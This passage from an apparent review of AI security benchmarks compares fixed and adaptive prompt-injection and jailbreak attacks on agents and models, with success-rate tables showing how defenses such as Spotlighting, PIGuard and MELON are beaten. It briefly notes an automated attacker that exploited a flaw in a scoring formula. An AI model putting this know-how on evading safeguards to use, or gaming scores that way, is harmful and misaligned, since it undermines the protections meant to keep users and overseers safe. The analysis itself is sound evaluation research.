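After each attack, a short program inspects the simulated accounts to determine whether the attack worked, for instance by checking whether money has left the bank. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

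AgentDojo also supplies stock attacks, templates that insert the attacker's goal into fixed wording. In 2024 the strongest template succeeded in nearly half of cases against GPT-4o, then one of the best models available. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried four templates on each case and counted the best result, the success rate rose by about ten percentage points.

They did not intend defenses to be tested only on these templates. They wrote that a static benchmark "would be of limited use" and made it easy to add new attacks. They also predicted that one defense, which repeats the user's request after each tool result, would probably not withstand an attack designed against it. But several teams then reported results against the supplied attacks, which Nasr and colleagues say existing defenses "quickly beat". A benchmark can allow adaptive attacks and still end up as a fixed test, because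 running the supplied attacks takes much less work than designing new ones.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Three of the 12 defenses add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model, four screen text with a separate filter, and two use a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: gradient-based optimization, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an automated search that repeatedly revises its earlier attempts, and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, they chose the attackers that seemed most likely to beat it.

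Stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompting defenses, Spotlighting, which marks off text from different sources, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. The automated search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request in the test.

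The 1% was a favourable case. The table shows attack success rates for seven defenses on two models, first under one stock template and then under the automated search, which could query the agent up to 800 times per case:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stock | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
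| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, attacks using the stock template all fail even without a defense, so they can't be used to measure whether any of the defenses help. A team that added a useless filter to this model could truthfully report that no attacks succeeded.

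The search succeeded least often against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, PIGuard or Model Armor, at between 47% and 56% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to break these defenses too, but did not run one. They also conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness. That conclusion doesn't fit well with their GPT-5 Mini results, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 test cases, sampling error alone would rarely produce a 28-point difference, although the search's results also vary a lot from run to run.

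PIGuard held up best on Gemini, at 71%, but it also stopped the agent from doing much of its work. When there was no attack, Gemini completed 74% of user tasks without PIGuard and 39% with it.

MELON is a defense that runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On a Llama model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defense worked. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, its success rate rose to 95%.

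Nasr and colleagues picked the defenses to cover different techniques, so we can't estimate from their results what share of all defenses would fail. They also left out agents that plan their actions before reading any outside text. An injection can't change a plan that is already fixed, so the attack would have failed automatically in most of the chosen cases. Such agents can handle fewer kinds of task because they can't choose their next action based on what they read.

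### People did better than automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare the contest with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one contestant succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

The comparison favours the people because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone in a large group succeeded, whereas the search ran only once. Three participants each tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. Several independent runs of the search might therefore have closed much of the gap.

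Most individual attempts in the contest failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of six models, but participants still found 69 injections that worked. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a security team that saw only the success rate per attempt might wrongly think the defense was nearly sound.

### The same gap in other tests

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found a similar gap nine months earlier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the institute's January 2025 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The model had been among the best at resisting the stock attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart wrote new attacks using some of the office tasks and tried them on others, where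 the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

An automated search may make hundreds of attempts at each test case, while the stock attack gets only one, so part of the search's advantage may come from the extra attempts. CAISI's design rules out that explanation for the rise from 11% to 81%, because it scored attacks that the testers had already finished writing, on tasks they had not used to develop them. The rise therefore came from better attacks.

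CAISI separately measured the effect of repeated attempts and found that the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so the agent evidently resisted some goals much more consistently than others.

More recent models show the gap too. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a web-browsing agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. When replayed unchanged, these injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When an automated attacker could revise them in response to the agent's behavior, the success rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% for five other models.

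### Why one study found a smaller gap

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller difference. They tested seven defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and took the most successful attack of each type:

| Defense | Best of five fixed attacks | Best of six adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
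| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Average | 21.7% | 41.8% |

On a second small model, the average gap was 11.5 points instead of 20.1.

One reason is that the fixed test was harder. He and colleagues used the best of five fixed attacks for each defense, while Nasr and colleagues' table uses a single template. Averaging over the five would have lowered the fixed figure from 21.7% to about 13%. Several defenses also did so badly against fixed attacks that an adaptive attacker had little left to gain. The figure for Spotlighting, for instance, rose only from 45.7% to 52.5%.

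The adaptive attackers were also weaker. The most successful attack used a model with about four billion parameters to propose changes, with up to 200 attempts per case, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 attempts. Even with no defense, the best adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded only 57.5% of the time, so no defense could have looked as badly broken as those in the earlier study.

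The choice of test cases probably widened the gap. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases, chosen because a simple attack already worked on the undefended model. The fixed attacks covered all 420 cases. The adaptive figures are therefore based on unusually vulnerable cases, and each case changes a figure by 2.5 percentage points.

The three defenses that did best against fixed attacks all got much worse against adaptive ones, with PIGuard going from 5.7% to 50.0%. He and colleagues explain that most such defenses check whether a text resembles a known injection, so an attacker can keep the goal and change the wording. The fixed test was still useful for ranking. MetaSecAlign came first under both fixed and adaptive attacks, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.7. Someone choosing among these seven defenses by the fixed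 scores would have picked the best one but greatly overestimated its safety.

### How published attacks go stale

A fixed attack set loses value once developers know what is in it. They can block the published inputs directly, as OpenAI may have done with JailbreakBench's archived attacks, or train on the benchmark's templates. Published attacks may also end up in the web text that later models learn from, without anyone intending it.

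AgentDojo's stock attacks became outdated quickly. The strongest template worked on GPT-4o nearly half the time in 2024, but in 2025 it never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense. An automated search for attacks still succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the search broke every time, but it was much less secure than the template's 0% success rate suggests.

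Attackers keep inventing new methods. The defense MetaSecAlign came out in July 2025, and the attack ChatInject followed in September. He and colleagues included ChatInject among their five fixed attacks. In their tests on a small Llama model, MetaSecAlign held the success rate of each of the four older attacks below 1.5%, but ChatInject succeeded 9.3% of the time. Newer attacks aren't always stronger, though. On Qwen3-4B, ChatInject did no better than the best of the older attacks.

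*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Attacks that only disguised the wording of a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns totalling 50,000 attempts, while adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

The same study shows that results also go out of date when the model changes. On matched attacks, the success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for a minor update. Part of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from declining to engage. But the update did become less robust to at least one kind of attack, single-message persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. A customer relying on the earlier score could not have predicted this from the version number.

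### What a pass and a failure each show

If a fixed attack succeeds within the threat model and the test scores it correctly, the defense is weak against that attack, however old it is. If every attack on the list fails, the result shows only that those attacks failed on those tasks, against that version of the system.

As with images, adding more test cases doesn't solve the problem. If a stock attack fails on all 80 test cases, its true success rate on similar cases is below about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. With 8,000 cases, the limit would be about 0.04%, but both limits apply only to the stock attack.

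Staleness makes a pass less informative and leaves the meaning of a failure unchanged. Let *r* be the share of defenses that are truly robust, and *q* the chance that a weak defense passes the test. If robust defenses always pass, then

$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{r}{r+q(1-r)} .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one defense in ten is robust and that robust defenses always pass the test, so any defense that fails is weak. When the attacks are new, weak defenses pass only 5% of the time, and a defense that passes has a 69% chance of being robust. Once developers have adapted to the attacks and weak defenses pass 90% of the time, that chance drops to 11%, barely above the 10% chance before the test.

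A failed adaptive attack also proves little by itself. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a defense against prompt injection, tested it against an automated attacker that learns from its successes. The attacker got no usable signal, so it could not improve. The researchers left these runs out of their results, writing that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claimed robustness only against attacks written in advance. Many papers could have avoided misleading readers by limiting their claims in the same way.

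Some adaptive attacks are weak. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that generates new injections for each defense, and on a number of defenses these did worse than AgentDojo's stock template. In tests by He and colleagues, one of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against Spotlighting 12.5% of the time, while the best fixed attack reached 45.7%. Testers should therefore run both kinds and count a case as broken if either succeeds, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks on images. Readers also need to know how much effort went into an adaptive attack, because the label only describes how it was designed.

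A low score on a fixed set is useful for estimating the risk from people who reuse known attacks. The injections that Chen and colleagues found on real websites reused known attacks, and they rarely succeeded. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. For a company that faces mostly such attackers today, an attack success rate of 4% or less is useful information. But it would be a poor guide to what happens once someone has a reason to target that company's agent in particular.

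### When xAI read a low score as robustness

In August 2025, the AI company xAI reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo in its *Grok 4 Model Card*. From this, the company concluded that it could "observe robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation", which was a set of protective instructions in the model's prompt. The model card does not mention any adaptive attack on the agent.

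Nasr and colleagues cite this document as an example of testing with a fixed set of known attacks. Their contest included Grok 4, and participants beat every challenge. With no added defense, between 1.5% and 14.3% of submissions against Grok 4 succeeded, depending on the task. The contest probably ran without xAI's protective instructions, so its results don't refute the 2%. But people who could adapt their attacks hijacked the underlying model, a possibility xAI did not address in its conclusion.

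xAI soon used almost the same words for a much worse result. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days later, also reports that the company observed "robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation", next to an AgentDojo attack success rate of 26.9, presumably a percentage. At that rate, stock attacks alone hijacked the agent in more than a quarter of cases. For this model, the problem was not that the benchmark had missed a weakness. The benchmark had found one, and the company described the result as robustness anyway.

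A later result shows why developers should keep running fixed tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, up from 0.02 for Grok 4. If xAI ran the two tests the same way, the newer model was far easier to hijack with attacks that had been public for almost two years. Repeating the same test is an easy way to catch such a decline, and a team that used different attacks each time might have missed it.

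### What the critics take from benchmarks

Supporters of benchmarks can reply that the critics' evidence depends on benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench and their agent tasks from AgentDojo. The contrast between 2% and 96% for MetaSecAlign is convincing because both figures come from AgentDojo tasks and the same kind of program checked whether the attack worked. CAISI also used AgentDojo, as did He and colleagues. All three groups changed the attacks but kept most of the rest of the benchmark.

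These adaptive tests needed reliable scoring as much as any leaderboard does. One attacker that Nasr and colleagues were training learned to earn high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring formula, without really defeating the defense. The researchers then checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the contest, AgentDojo's automatic checks were sometimes wrong, and human judges had to settle appeals. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, including fixing errors in its test cases. An attacker who adapts to a defense will also find mistakes in the scoring, so reliable scoring matters more in adaptive testing.

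Without a common procedure, it is also hard to compare defenses. Nasr and colleagues concede that their numbers aren't necessarily comparable, since they followed each paper's own setup and chose different attackers. The prompting defense RPO failed against 98% of attacks and PIGuard against 71%, but RPO was tested against jailbreaks on HarmBench and PIGuard against injections on AgentDojo. We can't conclude from these figures that PIGuard is the better defense. Researchers need a matched comparison to decide which idea to build on.

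Nasr and colleagues' table of seven defenses on AgentDojo comes closer to a standardized benchmark. Every defense faces the same tasks and the same search, whose settings the researchers did not tune, so the search works much like a fixed attack. This search separates the defenses far better than the stock template does. But they warn against treating their attacks as a target, because researchers could then build defenses that stop this particular search, much as gradient masking stops standard attacks on images.

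By November 2026, researchers who design adaptive attacks were themselves complaining about the lack of standards. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that new attacks are generally hard to compare with earlier ones because few have reproducible implementations. It also shows how much a score depends on the attacker's budget. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

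## Benchmarks that renew, withhold or price their attacks

Published attacks become outdated, defenses become overfitted to them, and the result of an adaptive attack depends on how much the attacker spends. Three benchmarks from 2026 each address one of these problems while keeping a common protocol. Jailbreak Foundry uses AI agents to add newly published attacks quickly. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train on them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates how much an attacker would have to pay to find a reliable jailbreak.

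### Rebuilding published attacks with AI agents

A benchmark of published attacks needs constant upkeep. For each new paper, someone has to understand the method, write code that fits the benchmark, and check that the attack works as well as reported. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, gave this job to AI agents, which work in four steps:

1. A planner reads the paper, and the original code if there is any, and writes a specification.
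2. A coder turns the specification into a program that runs on a shared framework.
3. An auditor compares the program with the specification line by line and sends it back for correction, up to a fixed number of times.
4. The system runs the attack under the paper's own conditions, as far as possible, and compares the attack success rate with the published one.

The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but positive and negative differences cancel out in that figure. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and six of the 30 were off by more than ten points.

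The small mean deviation suggests that the collection as a whole is about as strong as the papers reported. The 5.7 figure is more relevant for comparing two individual attacks, because a lead of five points could easily come from the rebuilding.

The procedure is also biased towards attacks that come out too strong. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, a second agent tried to find and fix the cause. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Attacks that exceeded their published rate got no such check. One of these succeeded 88% of the time instead of the published 68%, partly because the new version handled retries better, which makes it a somewhat different attack from the one in the paper.

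Having the original code helped. The 22 attacks rebuilt with code had success rates averaging about two percentage points above the published ones, while the eight rebuilt from the paper alone averaged about 4.5 points below. Five attacks were also rebuilt both ways, and succeeded 86.3% of the time with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five because the rebuilt versions had done unusually well, so the usual benefit is probably smaller. Even so, automation has not removed the need for researchers to publish their code.

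### A low average with one severe failure

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did best by far, with an average attack success rate of 9.13%. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but one, which disguises the harmful request, succeeded 82% of the time.

If the benchmark counted a success by any attack, as AutoAttack does, the model's score would be at least 82%. The 9.13% figure is useful for describing how the model handles a typical published attack, but using it to measure security repeats DEEPSEC's mistake of averaging over attacks.

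This result is a good argument for broad, frequently updated collections. A benchmark of ten attacks picked at random from these 30 would have left out the 82% attack two times out of three. The next most successful attack on this model worked 51.1% of the time, and such a benchmark would have missed both 44% of the time.

So far, the project has shown that adding attacks takes little effort, but it hasn't shown that anyone will keep adding them. The paper is from July 2026, its newest attack is from December 2025, and the models it tested were already old. Fang and colleagues plan to add new papers automatically and to publish numbered versions of the benchmark. They will need the versions because each added attack changes the test. A model's score could get worse from one year to the next just because the list of attacks had grown. Researchers can rule that out by running the new model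 on the old list or, if the old model is still available, by running it on the new list.

Renewal doesn't stop developers from fitting their defenses to the test either. Because the code is public, they can train against every attack in it. Criminals can also run the attacks more easily, a risk Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the rebuilt attacks search for inputs that work on the model being tested, but their methods come from earlier papers and were not designed to beat that model's particular defense.

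### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons takes the opposite approach to publication. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Each model received the requests in plain form and as transformed by known jailbreak methods. An automated judge marked every reply as safe or unsafe. The results cover 11 jailbreaks, each sent as a single message.

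The Resilience Gap is the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share of safe replies under attack. Over all eight models, 11.08% of replies to plain requests were unsafe, and 18.65% of replies under attack were. The gap is therefore

$$(100 - 11.08) - (100 - 18.65) = 88.92 - 81.35 = 7.57 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Testing models with both plain requests and jailbreaks separates the effect of the jailbreaks from the unsafe replies a model would give anyway. The difference was largest for violent crime, where 1.56% of replies were unsafe for plain requests and 16.67% for jailbreaks. A test with plain requests alone would have made violent crime look like the safest category.

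The overall gap of 7.57 points comes almost entirely from the three smaller models, whose gaps averaged about 21 points. The five larger ones must therefore have averaged close to zero. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between the two groups as preliminary because there are only eight models.

The figure also does not show progress. An earlier version of the benchmark, v0.5, reported a gap of 19.8 points, but MLCommons has since changed the models, requests, attacks and judge. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as an improvement in safety. The two releases are no easier to compare than two unrelated papers. Running both versions on a few of the same models would have allowed a comparison.

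### Why some gaps are negative

Three of the larger models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, which means they gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to plain requests. GPT-OSS-120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points.

A low or negative gap is not necessarily good news, because the gap measures a change and not a level. Three imaginary models show how it can mislead:

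| Model | Unsafe replies, plain requests | Unsafe replies, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no safeguards | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Refuses plain requests but not disguised ones | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| Cannot understand disguised requests | 12% | 5% | −7 points |

The model with no safeguards has a better gap than the second model but is far more dangerous. MLCommons avoids this problem by basing its grades on the rate of unsafe replies under attack relative to a reference model.

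Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations for the negative gaps and say that their results can't distinguish between them:

- The model recognizes the form of the jailbreak and refuses, whatever the request inside it.
- The model doesn't understand the disguised request, so its reply is harmless.
- The judge doesn't understand a disguised reply and marks harmful content as safe.

Chance may also play a part, because each model answered only 264 plain requests, which gives an unsafe rate of around 11% a margin of error of nearly four points. The choice of requests may also have narrowed the gaps. MLCommons kept only requests that had drawn replies marked unsafe from at least two of 12 models in an earlier round. This removed requests that models always refuse, but it also favoured those that the judge tends to flag in their plain form, which would raise the unsafe rate on plain requests.

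Other evidence suggests that at least one of the three models is not robust. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of tests.

Testers could learn more by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless requests. A model that also refuses those is reacting to the form of the message, and one that gives a muddled answer probably failed to interpret it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that already scores answers to harmless requests alongside refusals of harmful ones, so that a model can't rank first by refusing everything.

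### What secrecy costs

MLCommons publishes the categories of attack, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withholds the specific attacks, their code, the transformed requests, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. Maple and colleagues want to keep developers from training on the attacks and criminals from using them. Misuse is a particular concern with open models, because nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

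The main drawback of withholding attacks is that outsiders can't repeat the test or check it for mistakes. Carlini was able to examine DEEPSEC's attacks, so he could show that its results were wrong. In the MLCommons results, several categories of attack succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time. Without the code, an outsider can't tell whether the models resisted those attacks or MLCommons implemented them badly.

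MLCommons meant to exclude any model that had helped to create the attacks, but its staff later discovered that Qwen 2.5 7B had helped to generate prompts for one of them. They had also used it to choose the attacks' settings, so the model's gap may be too large. Maple and colleagues disclosed the overlap, which readers could not have found themselves, and calculated that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

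The judge is also hard to check from outside. On 859 human-labelled replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would flag about 38% of the replies in the benchmark even if the model were perfectly safe. The measured rate of unsafe replies under attack was only 18.65%, so the judge must raise fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled replies. Nobody can correct the scores without knowing its false-alarm rate on the benchmark.

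MLCommons keeps full records and lets approved auditors and researchers examine them, but one of the reviews of the attack code so far was by a member organization rather than a critic. MLCommons also left out closed models, partly because testing them would have meant giving up control over who kept the secret prompts.

In return, MLCommons gets partial protection against fitting. The plain requests come from a public practice set, and the attacks come from published papers and other community sources. A developer who trained on every known jailbreak would probably cover most of the hidden ones, and the model's score would then show little about its resistance to new attacks.

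Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private and collects new attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. By early December 2026, the tracker had results for two models released the month before. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. This approach keeps the test current and hard to train on, but readers have to trust Gray Swan without seeing the test items.

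### What it costs to find a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports an attacker's effort as a sum of money. It uses a collection of 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

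They tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 that an experienced tester had put together from the same techniques. Running all of them on every request would have been too expensive, so they used three rounds:

1. Try each combination on eight requests per area, and keep it if it works on at least four.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the area. Those that work on at least 54 count as universal.

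The results divided the models sharply:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

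Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who knows which techniques tend to work would therefore pay less than the prices given.

But the random search, a cheap standard procedure, located these two models' weak points about as well as the expert did, although it greatly understated how weak they were. Across the ten pairings of a model with one of the five areas, the rank correlation between the expert's success rates and the random search's was 0.93. The correlation might have been lower if the expert had been free to invent new techniques.

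These tests took place in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but no newer results seem to have appeared by early December, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

### How FAR.AI calculates the price

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success. In simplified notation, the formula is

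$$\text{cost} = c \times \bigl[\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,\bigr] \times \frac{1}{u} \times r .$$

Here *c* is the price of one attempt. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, and a share *s* of the combinations do well enough to get a full test of 103 requests. A random combination passes both tests with probability *u*, so the attacker expects to try 1/*u* combinations. The factor *r*, which is at least 1, raises the estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another.

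Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the first test, 2% pass both, and *r* is 1. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average and goes through 50 combinations, so the expected cost is $17.50.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the five areas. The random search found none in biology for either model. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but the prices for individual areas are less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives a price of $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards and calls them its weakest. Under the formula, a cyber jailbreak costs $206, the highest price among the four areas where Grok failed.

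For models with no failures, the formula gives only a lower bound on cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. Timm and colleagues convert that limit into a minimum cost of $14,200. The bound applies to an attacker who draws at random from this pool of combinations, and one with a better method might pay much less.

The estimated cost of breaking a model also depends on what the company charges to use it. Because *c* is a factor in the formula, halving that charge would halve the estimate even if the safeguards stayed the same. As AI gets cheaper, defenses could therefore appear to weaken when they haven't. Researchers tracking progress over several years should report the number of attempts as well as the dollar cost.

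A jailbreak's price also doesn't measure how much damage it could do. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do, how widely they apply, and how easy they are to use. Such a rating would complement the price.

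### Why failing is decisive and passing is not

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist all readily discoverable jailbreaks built from the listed techniques. These techniques are easy to obtain, and other companies already use defenses that stop them, so a model that fails is open to attacks its developer could have prevented. In its announcement, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor, "not a clean bill of health", and a model that meets the standard may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

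The judge's errors skew the results in the same direction. When Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, it counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If a jailbreak never worked, the judge would report about two successes in 72 requests, far below the 54 needed. But a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold.

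In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. The judge may miss fewer successes from the strongest jailbreaks, since an earlier Grok model did have ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence that their biological safeguards are sound.

The most important omission is what Timm and colleagues call dynamic attacks, which repeatedly query the target model and revise the attack according to its replies. They excluded these because running such a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. By the standard's design, all 1,500 combinations therefore form a fixed attack set, although the pool is large enough for FAR.AI to draw a new set each time.

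Timm and colleagues note that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress. A test that uses fixed attacks is therefore good at identifying badly protected models but can't show how well protected the best ones are. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that expert testers had broken every leading model they tried, though this was taking much more effort than before.

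According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later and found nothing. The two results can both be correct, since Anthropic had fixed a known weakness and the test covered other known attacks.

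### Which objections each design answers

| Concern | Jailbreak Foundry | MLCommons v1.0 | FAR.AI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses fit the test | Attacks and code are public | Specific attacks are secret, but their types are known | Pool is very large, but most techniques are public |
| Attacks go stale | New papers take about half an hour each | Needs a new release | Needs new techniques and another round of tests |
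| Good scores create false confidence | A low average can hide a severe failure | A negative gap can look like robustness | A pass is explicitly inconclusive, but a high price can look like a guarantee |
| Outsiders need to check results | They can run the code | Only approved reviewers see the attacks | Public report is redacted; a fuller version is available on request |

Some of these benefits are easy to combine. MLCommons could use a system like Jailbreak Foundry to add recent attacks to its secret collection, and it could report its results as the cost of a successful attack. The conflict between secrecy and reproducibility is harder to resolve. An organizer could publish each set of attacks after replacing it, so others could check the old results. This would address the worry about fitting, because the published attacks would no longer count toward new results. But people could still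 misuse them, since old attacks may keep working against open models for as long as those models are in use.

Progress over time is also harder to track with all three designs than with RobustBench, which keeps using AutoAttack. Scores from different releases can't be compared unless the organizers run the old and new versions on some of the same models.

None of the three benchmarks includes an attacker who, like Nasr and colleagues, studies one defense and designs an attack to beat it. Newer, secret or more numerous attacks make a weak defense less likely to pass by accident, but in all three benchmarks the attack methods are chosen before the defense is known.

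## Fixed targets with open attacks

In some contests, the organizers fix the system, the attacker's goal and the scoring, and let anyone attack however they like. Entrants can study the target before they choose a method, and their results remain comparable because they all attacked the same system.

### Madry's public challenges

In *MNIST Challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited the public to attack a network they had trained to recognize the handwritten digits in MNIST. They published the network's design and training code but kept its weights (the numbers it had learned) secret. Entrants altered the 10,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and emailed them in. The organizers used a program to check that the changes stayed within the limit and to measure the network's accuracy on the altered images. They had also published a digital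 fingerprint of the model file, so anyone could later confirm that they had not swapped the network.

The best attack without access to the weights left the network 92.76% accurate. The group released the weights in October 2017, and ordinary PGD with 50 random restarts lowered accuracy to 89.62%. Outsiders then submitted 12 stronger attacks over nearly four years, the best of which lowered it to 88.00%. One of the 12 was Square Attack, which Croce and Hein also included in AutoAttack.

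A drop of only 1.62 points after years of open attack is good evidence that the first estimate was nearly right. The *CIFAR10 Challenge*, which had the same rules, gave a similar result. Its network was 47.04% accurate under PGD, and by August 2018 an outsider had lowered the figure to 44.71%. AutoAttack, which appeared about two years later, lowered it by less than a point more, to 44.04%.

But the challenges tested only one kind of attacker. In the warm-up to a later contest, a digit classifier trained by Madry's method scored 0% against an attack that shifted and rotated the digits. Each challenge also had a single well-known target. Madry and colleagues hoped that other researchers would open their own defenses to attack in the same way, but the RobustML site had too few volunteers to keep up with new defenses.

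### Attacks against defenses at NeurIPS 2017

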